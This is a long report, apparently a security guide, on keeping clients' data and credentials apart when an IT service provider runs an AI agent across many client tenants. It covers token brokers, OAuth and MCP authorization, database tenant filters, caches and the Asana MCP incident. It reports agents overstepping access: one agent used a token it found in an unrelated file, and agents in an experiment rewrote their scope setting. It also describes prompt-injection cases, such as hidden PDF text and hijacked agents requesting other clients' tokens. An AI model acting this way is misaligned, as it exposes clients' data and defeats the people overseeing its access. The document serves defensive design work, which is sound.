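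The clinic has no such service from its manufacturer. The backup software reports success every morning because it has copied everything the script specifies. The clinic finds out that its X-rays weren't being backed up only when a disk fails and they are lost.

None of the checks discussed so far would have caught this. The agent worked in the right tenant on a genuine ticket, and no attacker was involved. A search of the clinic's systems for the practice's data would also find nothing, because many clinics have a folder called "imaging".

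Cleaning the note when it was written might even have made the error harder to notice. A cleaner like the one Yang, Li and colleagues tested would probably remove the remark about the manufacturer, because it is a local detail, and leave the script alone. The next agent or engineer would then see the exclusion but not the reason for it, which was the only clue that the exclusion didn't apply to the clinic.

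The exception can also spread. After finishing the clinic's ticket, the agent may store a second note with the same script, and then a third for the next client. A search for backup instructions would then return several matching examples, and the exception would look like the provider's normal practice. Deleting the original note would leave the copies. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which agents learned new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

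The provider could have found the error before the disk failed by running the clinic's ticket with and without the practice's note and comparing the two scripts. A later section covers such tests.

### What learning across clients is worth

Providers have a good reason to use experience from one client in their work for another. An engineer who has fixed a fault at one client will fix it faster at the next, and clients pay partly for that experience. A fault that a small dental practice may see once in ten years may come up every few months for a provider with 40 clients.

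Hu and colleagues measured this benefit on tasks that involved finding and using the right controls on websites. When agents could draw on other users' experience as well as their own user's, the share of steps they got right rose by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. With Qwen, sharing added 4.1 points when the user's own history contained nothing about the website, 1.3 points when it covered about half of the tasks, and nothing when it covered nearly all of them. This suggests that sharing is more useful at a provider with many small clients, each with a short history.

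The benefit also depended on the quality of what the agents shared. In a separate comparison, sharing added 4.7 points when the experience came from human demonstrations, but only 0.3 when it came from the agent's own earlier attempts, including the failed ones. A provider that lets its agent fill a common memory without review may therefore gain little from it.

On the service tasks, all four models had higher average success when they shared only general procedures than when they also saw other users' preferences. This suggests it is sensible for the provider to share procedures across clients but look up each client's own settings separately.

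The backup script shows why the division is difficult in practice. "Skip the imaging folder" is one client's setting, but it looks like a step in a procedure. In the clinical tests, procedural rules also had the highest or second-highest rates after cleaning.

Even a general procedure can reveal confidential information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent records one scientist's preferred methods in a shared "playbook". A colleague who asks about the group's work may then learn of an unpublished project. Similarly, if a provider has only two law firms as clients and its shared memory gains a guide to merging two firms' email, the firm that isn't merging can guess that the other is planning a merger.

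Complete separation also has a drawback. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports an experiment with a shared medical memory in which isolating each user removed 71.4% of the stored entries that harmless questions would have retrieved. A narrower check on whose data each entry could be used for removed only 2.0%, and it stopped every attack by refusing commands that relied on another user's patient number. An excluded folder isn't tied to a particular person as a patient number is, so this check might well let the practice's backup rule through. Losing 71% of the entries also doesn't mean losing 71% of the benefit, which was only a few points in Hu and colleagues' website tests.

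On this evidence, a provider has a reasonable case for sharing procedures that an engineer has reviewed and stripped of any one client's exceptions. The case for pooling the agent's raw notes and scripts is weak, because unreviewed experience added almost nothing in the one test that measured it, and local rules survive cleaning in stored code. Review takes some of the skilled labor the agent was meant to save, but the provider needs to review a procedure only once to use it for all 40 clients, while an unreviewed exception can cause a separate failure at each one.

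## Giving the agent one client's credential at a time

An agent that resets a login for the dental practice needs access to one client's tenant, but the engineer's sign-in gives it access to 12. The provider can limit the session's access to what the task requires, so that the session neither holds nor can obtain a credential for the other 11 clients.

A credential broker can do this by keeping the long-lived secrets itself and giving the agent a short-lived, narrow token for each task. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a detailed design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The design divides the broker into two components. One decides whether to grant a request but has no access to the stored secrets, so an intruder who takes it over can't read them. The other can fetch secrets and issue tokens, but only after it receives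 a signed approval from the first.

### From ticket to token

Adapted to a provider, the process for the dental practice's ticket could run as follows:

1. The engineer opens the ticket, which the ticketing system has filed under the practice's client number.
2. Ordinary code outside the model reads that number, looks up the practice's tenant and fixes the client for the whole session. It does this before the model reads any of the ticket's text.
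3. The harness asks the broker for a token to reset login methods in that tenant. The request includes the engineer's identity, the agent's own identity and the ticket number.
4. The broker checks that the ticket is open and that the engineer has the right to do this work for the practice.
5. The broker signs in to the practice's tenant with an account whose only role there is resetting login methods, and passes the resulting token to the harness.
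6. The agent works, and the harness attaches the token to each request. If the model names the law firm's tenant, the request fails, because the token is valid only for the practice's.
7. The engineer closes the ticket, the session ends and the token expires. The next ticket starts a new session with a new token.

The second step departs from Hartman's draft, in which the agent writes the request itself, including the target and a justification. The broker has to ignore the justification, since a hijacked agent could write anything there. It compares the target with its policy and the agent's past behavior. But a provider's policy would list all 12 clients, and a request for any of them would look normal from an agent that regularly works for all 12. A hijacked agent that asked for the law firm's token would probably get it. The draft recommends monitoring for requests that don't fit the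 task, but this may reveal the problem only afterwards. To prevent it, the broker has to take the client from the ticket and refuse every other client until the session ends.

AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes a similar arrangement in which an MCP server receives the tenant's identity with each request and uses it to get credentials for that tenant only. In AWS's example, the tenants make the requests themselves, so their logins can identify them. The provider needs the ticket because an engineer's login doesn't identify a client.

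Fixing the client reduces E(p) in Baig and colleagues' formula from 12 clients to one. A successful injection can still make the agent do anything the token allows at the practice, including resetting the wrong person's login.

### Separate services or separate clients

Several standards help limit what a token can access, but most were designed to stop a token for one service from working on another. A token that works only for one ticketing service can still open all 40 clients' records there.

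*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way for a program to exchange one token for another. An agent must submit a token that represents the person it works for, and may add one that represents itself. It can also name the target service and the permissions it wants. The issuer can choose delegation, where the new token identifies both the person and the agent, or impersonation, where it identifies only the person and the service can't tell that an agent is acting.

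Narrowing the token is also optional. If a request names several targets, the token carries every requested permission at every target. With three permissions and 12 clients' tenants as targets, the token covers 36 combinations of permission and tenant, though the practice's ticket may require only one.

RFC 8707 adds a way to bind a token to one service, so that other services reject it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, requires the agent's software to give the MCP server's address, but nothing more specific, whenever it asks for a token. If one server handles all 40 clients at one address, the binding doesn't separate them. A provider could use the same check to keep the clients apart by running a server at a different address for each one.

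MCP also forbids a server to pass on the token it receives. If the harness calls a vendor's MCP server, which then calls Microsoft, the vendor's server must get a separate token from Microsoft's own issuer (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026). This prevents a token made for one service from working at another, but the second token may cover every client the vendor serves. In *MCPs identity crisis* (November 2025), the blogger peteski22 argued that MCP forbade passing tokens on but provided no standard way to get the second one. The official servers from Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each took one fixed key at setup.

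When an agent gives part of its task to another agent, it should pass on fewer rights than it has. Macaroons and Biscuit, two token formats, let a holder add limits but not remove them. The first agent might hold a token for login resets at the practice and give a second agent a version that only permits reading the sign-in log. This keeps clients separate if one of the limits restricts the token to a single client.

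| Measure | Keeps services apart | Keeps clients apart |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | If the request names one service | If the request names one client's tenant |
| Binding to a service (RFC 8707) | Yes | Only if each client has its own address |
| MCP's ban on passing tokens on | Yes | No |
| Narrowing at each step | If a limit names the service | If a limit names the client |
| Separate token for each tenant (GDAP, AWS roles) | Not necessarily | Yes |

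Limiting an agent to one client's credential is harder in Azure Lighthouse, because one token from the provider's tenant can work for every client that has delegated access to the same account. To separate the clients, the provider would need a different account for each client's delegation.

MCP's rules for adding permissions can make it harder to limit an agent to one client at a time. When a token lacks a permission, the agent's software should request a new token with all the earlier permissions plus the missing one. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, presents this as support for long tasks whose needs change. But if permissions are specific to clients, a session that moves from the practice to the law firm ends up with access to both, which is a good reason to start a new session for every ticket.

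### What current systems lack

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined whether common agent software would confine an agent that an attacker fully controls. They set eight requirements, including narrowing permissions at each step, short-lived tokens, revocation and checks outside the model. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization rules.

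By default, the first three met none of the eight requirements. They are toolkits for building agents and aren't presented as access controls, so a provider that builds on them has to add the controls itself. MCP fully met only the requirement for short-lived tokens and didn't support narrowing at all. Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP's support for revocation as partial in one table and absent in another. They also compared nine existing standards and formats with the requirements and found that none covered all eight.

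They then built a small broker and tested it in 2,000 random scenarios in which a hijacked agent had received part of another agent's task. With a shared token, the hijacked agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the test environment, but with the broker it could perform only those in its task, an average of 1.5. This follows from the design, because the broker refuses any action a token doesn't list. A provider can therefore add clients without extending the agent's reach. In another test, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. It took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, so speed is not a serious objection to the check itself. The tests did not use a live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

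In a broader review, Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. Two of the researchers rated all 70 combinations independently and settled their nine disagreements by discussion. Only two combinations, narrowing through capabilities and enforcement by sandboxes, received the top rating. The evidence for the first in agents is still mostly theoretical. Sandboxes control what a program can do on its own computer, but they can't determine whether a login reset belongs to the current ticket.

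No family did better than "partial" at limiting what an agent can gather over a whole task. A provider can have this problem even with single-client tokens if the broker gives one session 12 of them in a row.

Surapani and colleagues also rated three complete setups. The setup with agents from two organizations working together scored "none" on every requirement, because the organizations shared no sign-in system, rules or logs. They assembled that example from protocol descriptions rather than measuring real deployments. A provider working in Microsoft tenants is somewhat better off than in that example, since Microsoft runs the sign-in system for both sides.

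Many MCP servers don't use the available protections. Authorization is optional in MCP, and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that deployments often neglect it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey in which Zhou and colleagues found that over 40% of 7,973 servers on the public internet offered tools without any authentication. Some of those tools may only provide public information. Zhou's team also tested 119 servers that did use the standard login protocol and found at least one flaw in each.

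### When a client withdraws its consent

A client that ends its contract expects the provider's access to end too. Withdrawing a GDAP grant or deleting an AWS role stops the provider from getting new tokens, but tokens already issued may still work. RFC 8693 defines a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. So if someone cancels the engineer's token, the token the agent obtained with it can remain valid unless the system cancels that one too.

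Short token lifetimes limit how long access can continue after a client withdraws. If the client withdraws at a random moment during a token's lifetime, the token has half that lifetime left on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 30 seconds for the one-minute token in Hartman's sample request. The service decides how short a lifetime it will allow, so a provider may not be able to get a one-minute token. Hartman's broker can also cancel its own tokens early, but the provider controls the broker, so the client has to ask the provider to cancel them.

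Several IETF drafts address parts of this problem. Sweeney proposes that revoking a token should immediately revoke every token derived from it. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) covers how organizations with separate sign-in systems can share information about what an agent may do. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) calls for a consistent way to record who is acting for whom, which existing standards lack.

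None of these is a standard yet. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. Hartman's was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 and McGuinness's on 1 November. In August, Surapani and colleagues found that the broadest draft, AIMS, had no working group backing it. Even OAuth 2.1, the login protocol that MCP's authorization depends on, was still a draft. The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage, having published a concept paper in February 2026 on which existing standards might suit agents. A provider that installs a broker now can rely on the mature parts, such as AWS roles and token exchange, but shouldn't expect a client's systems to be able to process a record of which agent acted on which ticket.

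### Approval for high-impact changes

A narrow token is not evidence that anyone asked for the change an agent is making. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group CoSAI, illustrates this in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. In his example, hidden text in a PDF causes an agent to change a customer's email address, even though every credential involved is short-lived and correctly limited.

Brokers can hold riskier requests until a person approves them. In Hartman's draft, the software approves routine requests automatically in under 10 milliseconds. Moderately risky requests go to a person, and the broker refuses them if nobody answers within five minutes. Destructive or administrative changes also require the approver to pass a second login check.

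The dental practice's ticket asks for a login reset, which is an administrative change, so the agent would need the engineer's approval for one of its simplest jobs. To take invented numbers, if 40 clients each sent five tickets a day and one in ten needed approval, someone would have to judge 20 requests a day. People who see many similar requests tend to stop reading them.

Hartman suggests limiting how many requests an agent can send, forcing breaks after a run of approvals, and occasionally sending harmless requests that look suspicious to test whether the approver is alert. The draft offers no evidence on how well these measures work. Another weakness is that the human approver sees the agent's justification, which the deciding software must ignore, so a hijacked agent can still try to persuade the person. Surapani and colleagues would instead show the approver the exact operation, its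 target and the sources that influenced the agent, and let the approver narrow the request.

Kale recommends splitting a risky change into two steps. The agent drafts the change, and a separate tool carries it out only after checking the state of the session. At a provider, that tool could check that the client on the ticket matches the client whose account is about to change. Software does this more reliably than a tired engineer, who might mistake "Northgate Dental Laboratory" for "Northgate Dental".

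The draft also sends approval requests to the owner of the agent or the owner of the service, and at a provider both could be the provider's own staff. But the right person to approve a change to the law firm's sign-in rules may work at the law firm.

### Wrong clients, stray keys and the broker itself

A broker doesn't help if the session starts with the wrong client. If someone files the practice's ticket under Northgate Dental Laboratory, the broker issues a valid token for the laboratory, and the agent again disables the wrong reception account. The provider can reduce this risk by taking the client number from an authenticated login to its ticket portal. Identifying the client from an email is harder, because senders can forge addresses and a bookkeeper may work for two clients. If the code can't determine which client sent the ticket, it should stop and ask the engineer.

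A single-client token still helps a little in such a case, because an agent that can't find what the ticket describes can't move on to another tenant and has to report the problem.

Ordinary code can also mix up clients. Errico and colleagues mention a bug in the MCP server of Asana, the project management software company, that exposed customers' data to other customers. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* says two security instructors reported a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud in 2024 that could expose one customer's security findings to outsiders. Programmers can at least fix such bugs and test that they stay fixed.

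The agent may also find a way around the broker. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and a broker would not have stopped it as long as it could read that token. Hartman therefore wants network rules that block direct connections to the services, and regular searches of the services' logs for requests that didn't use the broker's tokens. Preventing such workarounds is probably the most laborious part for a provider, because its old scripts and tickets may contain passwords from years of work.

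The broker is itself a risk because it collects secrets in one place. Hartman's case for brokers begins with another program that does this, LiteLLM, which holds companies' keys for many AI services. In March 2026, attackers planted code in LiteLLM that stole credentials, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Splitting the broker in two helps, but an intruder who controls the component that issues tokens may still get working credentials. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also accepted a stolen token when the attacker could present the identity of the program the token belonged to. If the broker fails, work stops for all 40 clients until it recovers or two people authorize an emergency bypass.

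On balance the broker is still worth having, because the provider already keeps these secrets in a vault and the broker keeps them out of sessions that constantly read text from strangers. The broker needs at least as much protection as the vault, and the provider should run it on separate systems from the agents.

Old tools are the hardest to fit in, because some remote management and backup products may offer only one key that covers every client, leaving the broker nothing narrower to issue. For services that can't issue short-lived tokens, the weaker of Hartman's two options is for the broker to give the agent the real key and cancel it after the task. That makes little sense for a key that covers 40 clients, because the agent could reach all of them during the task and cancelling the key would interrupt everyone else's work.

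In the stronger version, the broker keeps the key and forwards the agent's requests. The agent can't steal the key, but it can still reach the wrong client unless the broker can parse each request and identify the client it concerns. Hartman lists the need to parse every service's format among the drawbacks. If the provider can't filter a tool's requests this way, it is safer to leave that tool to the engineers.

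## Enforcing the client boundary beneath the model

A token limited to one client works well in Microsoft's cloud, where each client has its own tenant. A provider's ticketing, billing and monitoring systems are harder to restrict this way, because they typically hold all 40 clients' records together. The dental practice's tickets may be in the same database table as the law firm's, distinguished only by a client number. The software between the agent and the database has to filter every query by that number. If a programmer forgets the filter in one tool, the agent can receive the law firm's tickets even though its token names only the practice.

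Baig and colleagues, who ran the 373-trial experiment with hotel data described earlier, also explain how to build such software. They assume that an attacker controls every request the agent makes, and try to make the answers safe anyway. Their design has five rules, and they evaluated it on the same hotel management system.

### The five rules

No tool may accept an argument that selects a tenant. The tool for looking up reservations changes like this, where `limit` is the maximum number of reservations to return:

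```
Before:  get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)
After:   get_reservations(limit)
```

With the old signature, the model fills in the hotel. The new signature has no hotel parameter, and the server refuses any call that includes a hotel. A provider could likewise replace `find_tickets(client_id, words)` with `find_tickets(words)`. This is the easiest of the five rules to follow. When a task requires the agent to choose a tenant, a separate tool lists the tenants the user is entitled to, and the server checks the agent's choice against that list.

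The server still has to identify the hotel a request concerns, and it may do so only from a token that the sign-in system has signed. The signature lets the server detect any later change to the token. A gateway in front of the server also deletes any other identity claim in the request. A signed token prevents the workaround from the experiment, in which agents rewrote their scope setting, because an agent can't forge the signature without the sign-in system's private key.

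When Baig and colleagues added hotels to a token without re-signing it, the live server refused the request. They tested the rest of the path in separate pieces and never sent a valid token through the whole live system. They also found that code can misread a genuine token. Python counts Arabic and Devanagari numerals as digits, so an early version of their code treated several group names that look different to an administrator as the same hotel.

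The filter that restricts a query to the permitted tenants must sit below the individual tools. If each tool adds its own filter, a system with 30 tools and 20 tables has up to 600 places where a programmer has to remember to add it. A missing filter causes no error, so the tool seems to work normally while returning data from tenants outside the permitted set.

The filter also has to cover joined tables. A join combines matching rows from two tables, such as a reservation and the record of the guest who made it. Filtering the reservations by hotel doesn't restrict the guest records. In the hotel system, a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a record that another hotel created, with that guest's name and phone number. In the worst relationship between two tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's data. In another relationship starting from the same table, only about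 0.0014% did, and roughly two fifths of all the relationships had at least one such row. A programmer is unlikely to guess which joins are dangerous, so the server automatically applies the filter to every joined table.

Providers' systems may well have similar links. A bookkeeper who works for two clients might have one contact record in the ticketing system, created under the first client and containing notes about that client. A ticket from the second client would then lead to those notes.

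Finally, every result passes through one function that reduces personal data, and nobody can switch it off. It masks phone numbers and email addresses and shortens dates of birth to the year, but leaves guests' names because a front desk has to know who is arriving. In a random sample of 500 production records, no full phone number or email address got through. However, masking is based on the column's name, so the function would miss a phone number in a column called "notes". It would therefore do little for a provider's tickets, which are mostly free text.

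### Filtering in the database or in the application

A system can apply the tenant filter in two places, and the stronger is the database engine. The tool server's database account can read only views, which are stored queries that look like tables, and each view includes the tenant filter. If a query names a table directly, MySQL, the database in this case, returns error 1142 because the account lacks permission.

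In the weaker arrangement, one module of the application adds the filter, and every tool has to send its queries through it. The module accepts only queries that the application has built with an entitlement attached. If a programmer passes it ordinary query text, the program stops with an error. But the database account can still read every row in the database, so any code that opens its own connection can too.

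| | Database engine | Application module |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | A view for each table, helper functions and a restricted account | None |
| A programmer forgets the filter | Can't happen | The program stops with an error |
| Code reads a table without going through the filter | The database refuses | The code gets every tenant's data |

Both arrangements deal with forgetfulness, which Baig and colleagues regard as the failure that occurs in practice. They differ when something bypasses the filter. If an agent that can run commands finds the tool server's database password, the application module does not protect the other 39 clients.

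Views in MySQL are not complete protection either. The list of permitted tenants is stored in a variable that the same database account can change, so an intruder who can run arbitrary commands on the connection can rewrite it. SQL Server has built-in row filters and can lock the list for as long as the connection lasts. How well a company can contain a hijacked agent therefore depends partly on which database it chose years earlier, probably for other reasons.

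The live hotel system uses the application module. The researchers tried the views only on a local copy with the same table structure, because changing the production database required formal approval. An automated inspection of the code found that every tool that reads the database goes through the module. This is good evidence about one version of the code, but a new tool could bypass the module, so the researchers recommend repeating the inspection continuously.

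The module also relies on a hand-written description of each table, which lists the tenant column and whether the table marks rows as deleted instead of removing them. Three entries were wrong, and one caused the system to return deleted rows. The team now checks the descriptions against the live database whenever it runs its tests.

A provider can use either arrangement only for databases it controls. For a ticketing system rented from a vendor, the provider can put its own tool server in front of it and remove the client argument there, but the vendor decides whether to filter joined tables.

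### What the filter costs

Strict filtering slows queries, mostly because of how databases find rows. Databases use indexes to avoid reading whole tables. Like the index at the back of a book, an index on the hotel column lists where each hotel's rows are, so a query about three hotels can go straight to those rows.

The stronger arrangement makes this difficult because the permitted hotels arrive as a list attached to the connection. The natural way to write the filter is as a function that checks whether a row's hotel number is on the list. The index stores hotel numbers, not the function's results, so the database has to scan the entire index and run the function on every entry. With three hotels on the list, a typical query took 5.8 seconds.

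Baig and colleagues made the query 57 times faster by turning the list into a small temporary table, so that the database looks up each of the three hotel numbers in the index. The query took 0.10 seconds and returned the same rows. Putting the three numbers directly into the query was slightly faster, at 0.08 seconds, but it requires the application to write the filter itself, which the stronger arrangement is meant to avoid.

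The faster method requires an index on the hotel column, which about a fifth of the tables available to the agent lacked. The database read those tables in full however the filter was written. One old table stored hotel numbers as text, so when a query compared them with ordinary numbers, the database had to convert every value first. It estimated that this would take about 1,500 times as much work as the best method.

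The live system ran into another problem as the number of hotels grew. The table shows the typical time, in seconds, for the live module's query and the query that views would use.

| Hotels in the entitlement | Application module | Database views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 10.0 | Not measured |
| 20 | 10.1 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 10.8 | Not measured |

The module's query takes nearly ten times as long with 15 hotels as with 10. For each query, a database chooses the plan it estimates will take the least work. Every query from the module selects undeleted rows that belong to the permitted hotels, and the database has one index for hotels and another for deletions. It uses the hotel index for up to 10 hotels, but by 15 it has switched to the deletion index and reads a large part of the table regardless of how many hotels are on the list.

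The researchers blame the lack of an index covering both columns together. They think adding one would also remove most of the delay the filter ordinarily adds. With three hotels, the full filter added 387 milliseconds to a query, 346 of which came from checking for deleted rows. They couldn't test this fix because they were working on a read-only copy of the database.

An engineer with 12 clients would fall between the two measurements, but that is a coincidence. The threshold depends on this system's tables and data, and another system might have it at 5 tenants, at 500 or nowhere. Providers should test speed with their largest entitlements, because a system that works well for an engineer with three clients may not for a colleague with 20. A credential for one client avoids this jump, though the module was oddly slow with one hotel as well, because the database used yet another query plan.

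Strict filtering can also make answers incomplete. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel number, so the filter hid them from everyone. This is safer than showing them to everyone, but an agent that counts rows in such a table will report the wrong total with no sign of a problem.

### How shared software leaks under a well-behaved agent

An agent can request the right client's data with the right token and still receive another client's data, because programs reuse things to save time.

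Opening a database connection is slow, so most programs keep several open and reuse them for one request after another. In the hotel design, the list of permitted tenants stays with the connection. If the program doesn't replace the list before reusing the connection, a request made for one tenant runs with another's permissions. Every query is correct, and nothing unusual appears in the log.

Baig and colleagues avoid this by opening a fresh connection for every request. They had described the delay as negligible until they measured it at 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical filtered query. Connecting and logging in took 512 milliseconds, and setting up the session took the other 126. The connection ran through an encrypted private network to a distant server, so a database in the same building would respond much faster. An agent that made 20 lookups for one ticket would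 lose about 13 seconds, which seems tolerable for work that nobody is watching. The researchers now think reusing connections and resetting the list each time would be better, but they haven't built this, and a mistake in the reset would cause the same silent leak.

A similar flaw affected the official TypeScript toolkit for writing MCP servers. Programs that connect to a server number their own requests, so two programs can use the same number. According to GitHub's security notice *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a server that handled both requests through one shared component could confuse them and send a response to the wrong program. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected, with a fix in 1.26.0.

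Tokens limited to one client would not have prevented this. The server could check the law firm's token, correctly fetch the law firm's tickets, and then deliver them to the session working for the dental practice.

Caches cause a similar problem. A cache stores the answer to each request under a label so that the server can return it again without repeating the work. Many programs build the label from the tool's name and arguments. This was safe with the old signature because the label for `get_reservations` included the hotel. Once the server's developers remove the hotel argument, every hotel's request for ten reservations gets the same label, and the cache may return one hotel's answer to another. A developer who follows the first of the five rules therefore has to add the tenant from the signed token to every cache label.

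Search indexes are copies, so a filter in the original database doesn't apply to them. If a provider copies 40 clients' documents into one index so that its agent can search by meaning, the index needs its own filter, and it matters when that filter runs. Suppose the index finds the ten best matches among all clients' documents and only then removes those that don't belong to the dental practice. If every client has a similar number of relevant documents, an average of 0.25 documents will remain per search. The agent will usually conclude that the practice has nothing on the subject, and a developer who sees these empty results may be tempted to loosen the filter. AWS avoids the problem in its example design by giving each tenant a separate search database.

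Companies that host language models also use caches. If many requests begin with the same long text, the host can store the processed text and reuse it. For Anthropic's Claude models, the cache boundary depends on where a customer runs them. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a third-party guide, says that Anthropic's own service separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI separate them only by organization. The organization is normally the provider itself, so all 40 clients' sessions would share one cache unless the provider uses a service with workspaces and gives each client its own.

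The danger here appears small. The host reuses stored work only when a new request starts with the same text, so the cache doesn't add one client's records to another's context window. But the host reports how much of each request came from the cache, so someone who can send requests and see those figures might be able to confirm a guess that another session had recently sent a particular text. Usually only the provider's staff and software have that access.

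A provider can reduce even this risk by limiting what it caches. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes an automatic mode in which the cached portion grows with the conversation and so comes to include clients' records. Developers can instead mark where caching should stop. If a provider puts the mark right after its standing instructions, it caches only text that is the same for every client and still saves on repeating that text in every session.

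### The Asana incident

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could use AI tools with their Asana data. On 4 June it found that the server might have shown customers' data to other organizations. Asana later told investors in a quarterly report that "a flaw in the implementation of our Model Context Protocol feature" had potentially made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature.

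Asana's notice to customers, which UpGuard (2025) quotes, was similarly cautious. It said that the bug could have "potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the MCP server, and that the incident did not result from "a hack or malicious activity". Asana asked customers to review what they had recently received from the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else. This is difficult when the recipient is an AI tool, which may already have included the data in a summary.

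IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status page, shows that on 5 June Asana announced only that the server was "undergoing maintenance". Asana first mentioned a bug on the page on 16 June, the day it notified customers and 12 days after it had found the problem. The server came back on 17 June. According to Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, Asana had reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect by hand.

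TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that Asana told the news site BleepingComputer the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers. That is less than 1% of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers. The figure probably includes customers whose data never reached anyone else, because Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organization's data.

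The technical cause is not public. Asana's incident notice gave no details of the coding error, and a spokesperson didn't answer Lyons's questions about it. Outsiders have offered two explanations, but Asana has confirmed neither. The security company Adversa AI attributes the exposure to cached results that the server returned without rechecking which organization was asking. Levy, in *Asana's MCP Bug Wasn't Unique*, describes a confused deputy problem, but infers this from UpGuard's summary.

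The two explanations would require different fixes. If the server acted as a confused deputy, taking the organization from a signed token might have prevented the exposure. If the fault was in a cache, the server could have followed every rule about database queries and still returned the wrong data, because a request answered from the cache never reaches the database. Without knowing which explanation is correct, other companies can't use the incident to check their own servers for the same mistake.

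In either case, the customers could do very little. They were using a feature as Asana intended, no attacker was involved, and the error was in software they couldn't inspect. A provider is in the same position with every vendor whose MCP server it connects to its agent.

### Twelve clients on the credential

Baig and colleagues aim to ensure that every row a session reads belongs to some tenant in the entitlement of the person it works for. They acknowledge that this entitlement may cover more than the one tenant the session is meant to serve. In the formula from the earlier section, the rules guarantee that an agent can't read beyond Reachable(p), but they don't make Reachable(p) any smaller.

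For an engineer with 12 clients, removing the client argument could even make accidental exposure more likely, because the filter admits rows from any tenant on the token and the caller can no longer limit a search to one. If the agent calls `find_tickets("backup failed")` while working for the dental practice, matching tickets from all 12 clients may enter the context window, even though the agent hasn't disobeyed anyone or requested another client's data. In the experiment, the server avoided this by tying each session to a single hotel.

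The tool that lets an agent pick from a list of permitted tenants has the opposite weakness. It keeps the clients' rows apart, but the model again chooses the tenant. Injected text can influence that choice, and the server will accept any of the 12 on the list.

The logs wouldn't reveal either mistake. They record which tables a query touched but not which tenants the filter allowed, so a query for the law firm looks the same as one for the practice. The goal also covers only reading, so a provider would need equivalent checks on tools that make changes, such as one that resets a login.

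The five rules confine the agent's reading to the practice's records if the token names only the practice, as it would with a credential broker. But a token for 12 clients lets the agent read the records of all 12, even when the rules work perfectly.

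## Separating context and memory, and doing work that spans clients

A credential broker and database filters limit what an agent can fetch, but they don't affect what it has already read. If the engineer moves from the dental practice's ticket to the law firm's in the same session, the agent can copy a dental patient's name into the law firm's ticket, using a token that permits replies to that ticket.

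Operating systems solved a similar problem by giving each running program its own memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate equivalent in current agents. Successive tool calls add to the same context. When the software summarizes a long conversation to save space, it removes some old text, but only as a side effect, and the summary may keep the wrong client's details.

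### What has to be separate

One client's text can reach another client's work through:

- the conversation, which holds every ticket, tool result and reply so far
- memory, where a search may return another client's note
- files, such as an exported user list or a script in a working folder
- logs, which may record tool results in full and which an agent may search when it investigates a fault
- cached results, which a program may return to the wrong session
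- summaries that one agent writes for another

Summaries can also change the information they pass on. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers questioned the agent in a new one. The agent sometimes recorded the claim in its notes with more confidence than the user had expressed. If an office manager guesses that the X-ray vendor keeps copies, the next agent could read that guess as fact.

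Some systems save the model's processed form of a text and reuse it in later requests. In another experiment that Lin and colleagues summarize, reusing this saved state led to different decisions than processing the same visible text afresh, because the state carried information from the context where it was created. An operator therefore can't confirm that such a cache is free of another client's data just by reading the text.

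*Securing the Agent* (2026) argues that clients can share a model and only the context needs separating, since a separate model for every tenant would cost too much. This assumes that nobody trains the model on clients' data. A model trained on 40 clients' tickets might reproduce them whatever its context contains.

### Four ways to keep clients apart

| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
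|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session for each client | Text carrying over in the conversation | Shared memory, files and logs | Repeated setup |
| Separate memory stores | A search returning another client's note | Code that opens the wrong store | No learning across clients |
| Labeled entries in one store | The same, if code filters by label before the model reads anything | Missing or wrong labels | Every program that writes a note must label it |
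| Instructions alone | Some leaks, depending on the model | Everything the model misjudges | Little to set up, but some refused work |

Instructions are the easiest protection to add but the least dependable. As described earlier, the single agents that Gupta and colleagues tested leaked despite a strong privacy instruction. Privacy training didn't clearly help either. A small model trained this way passed on about 76% of the facts it should have left out, whatever instruction it received.

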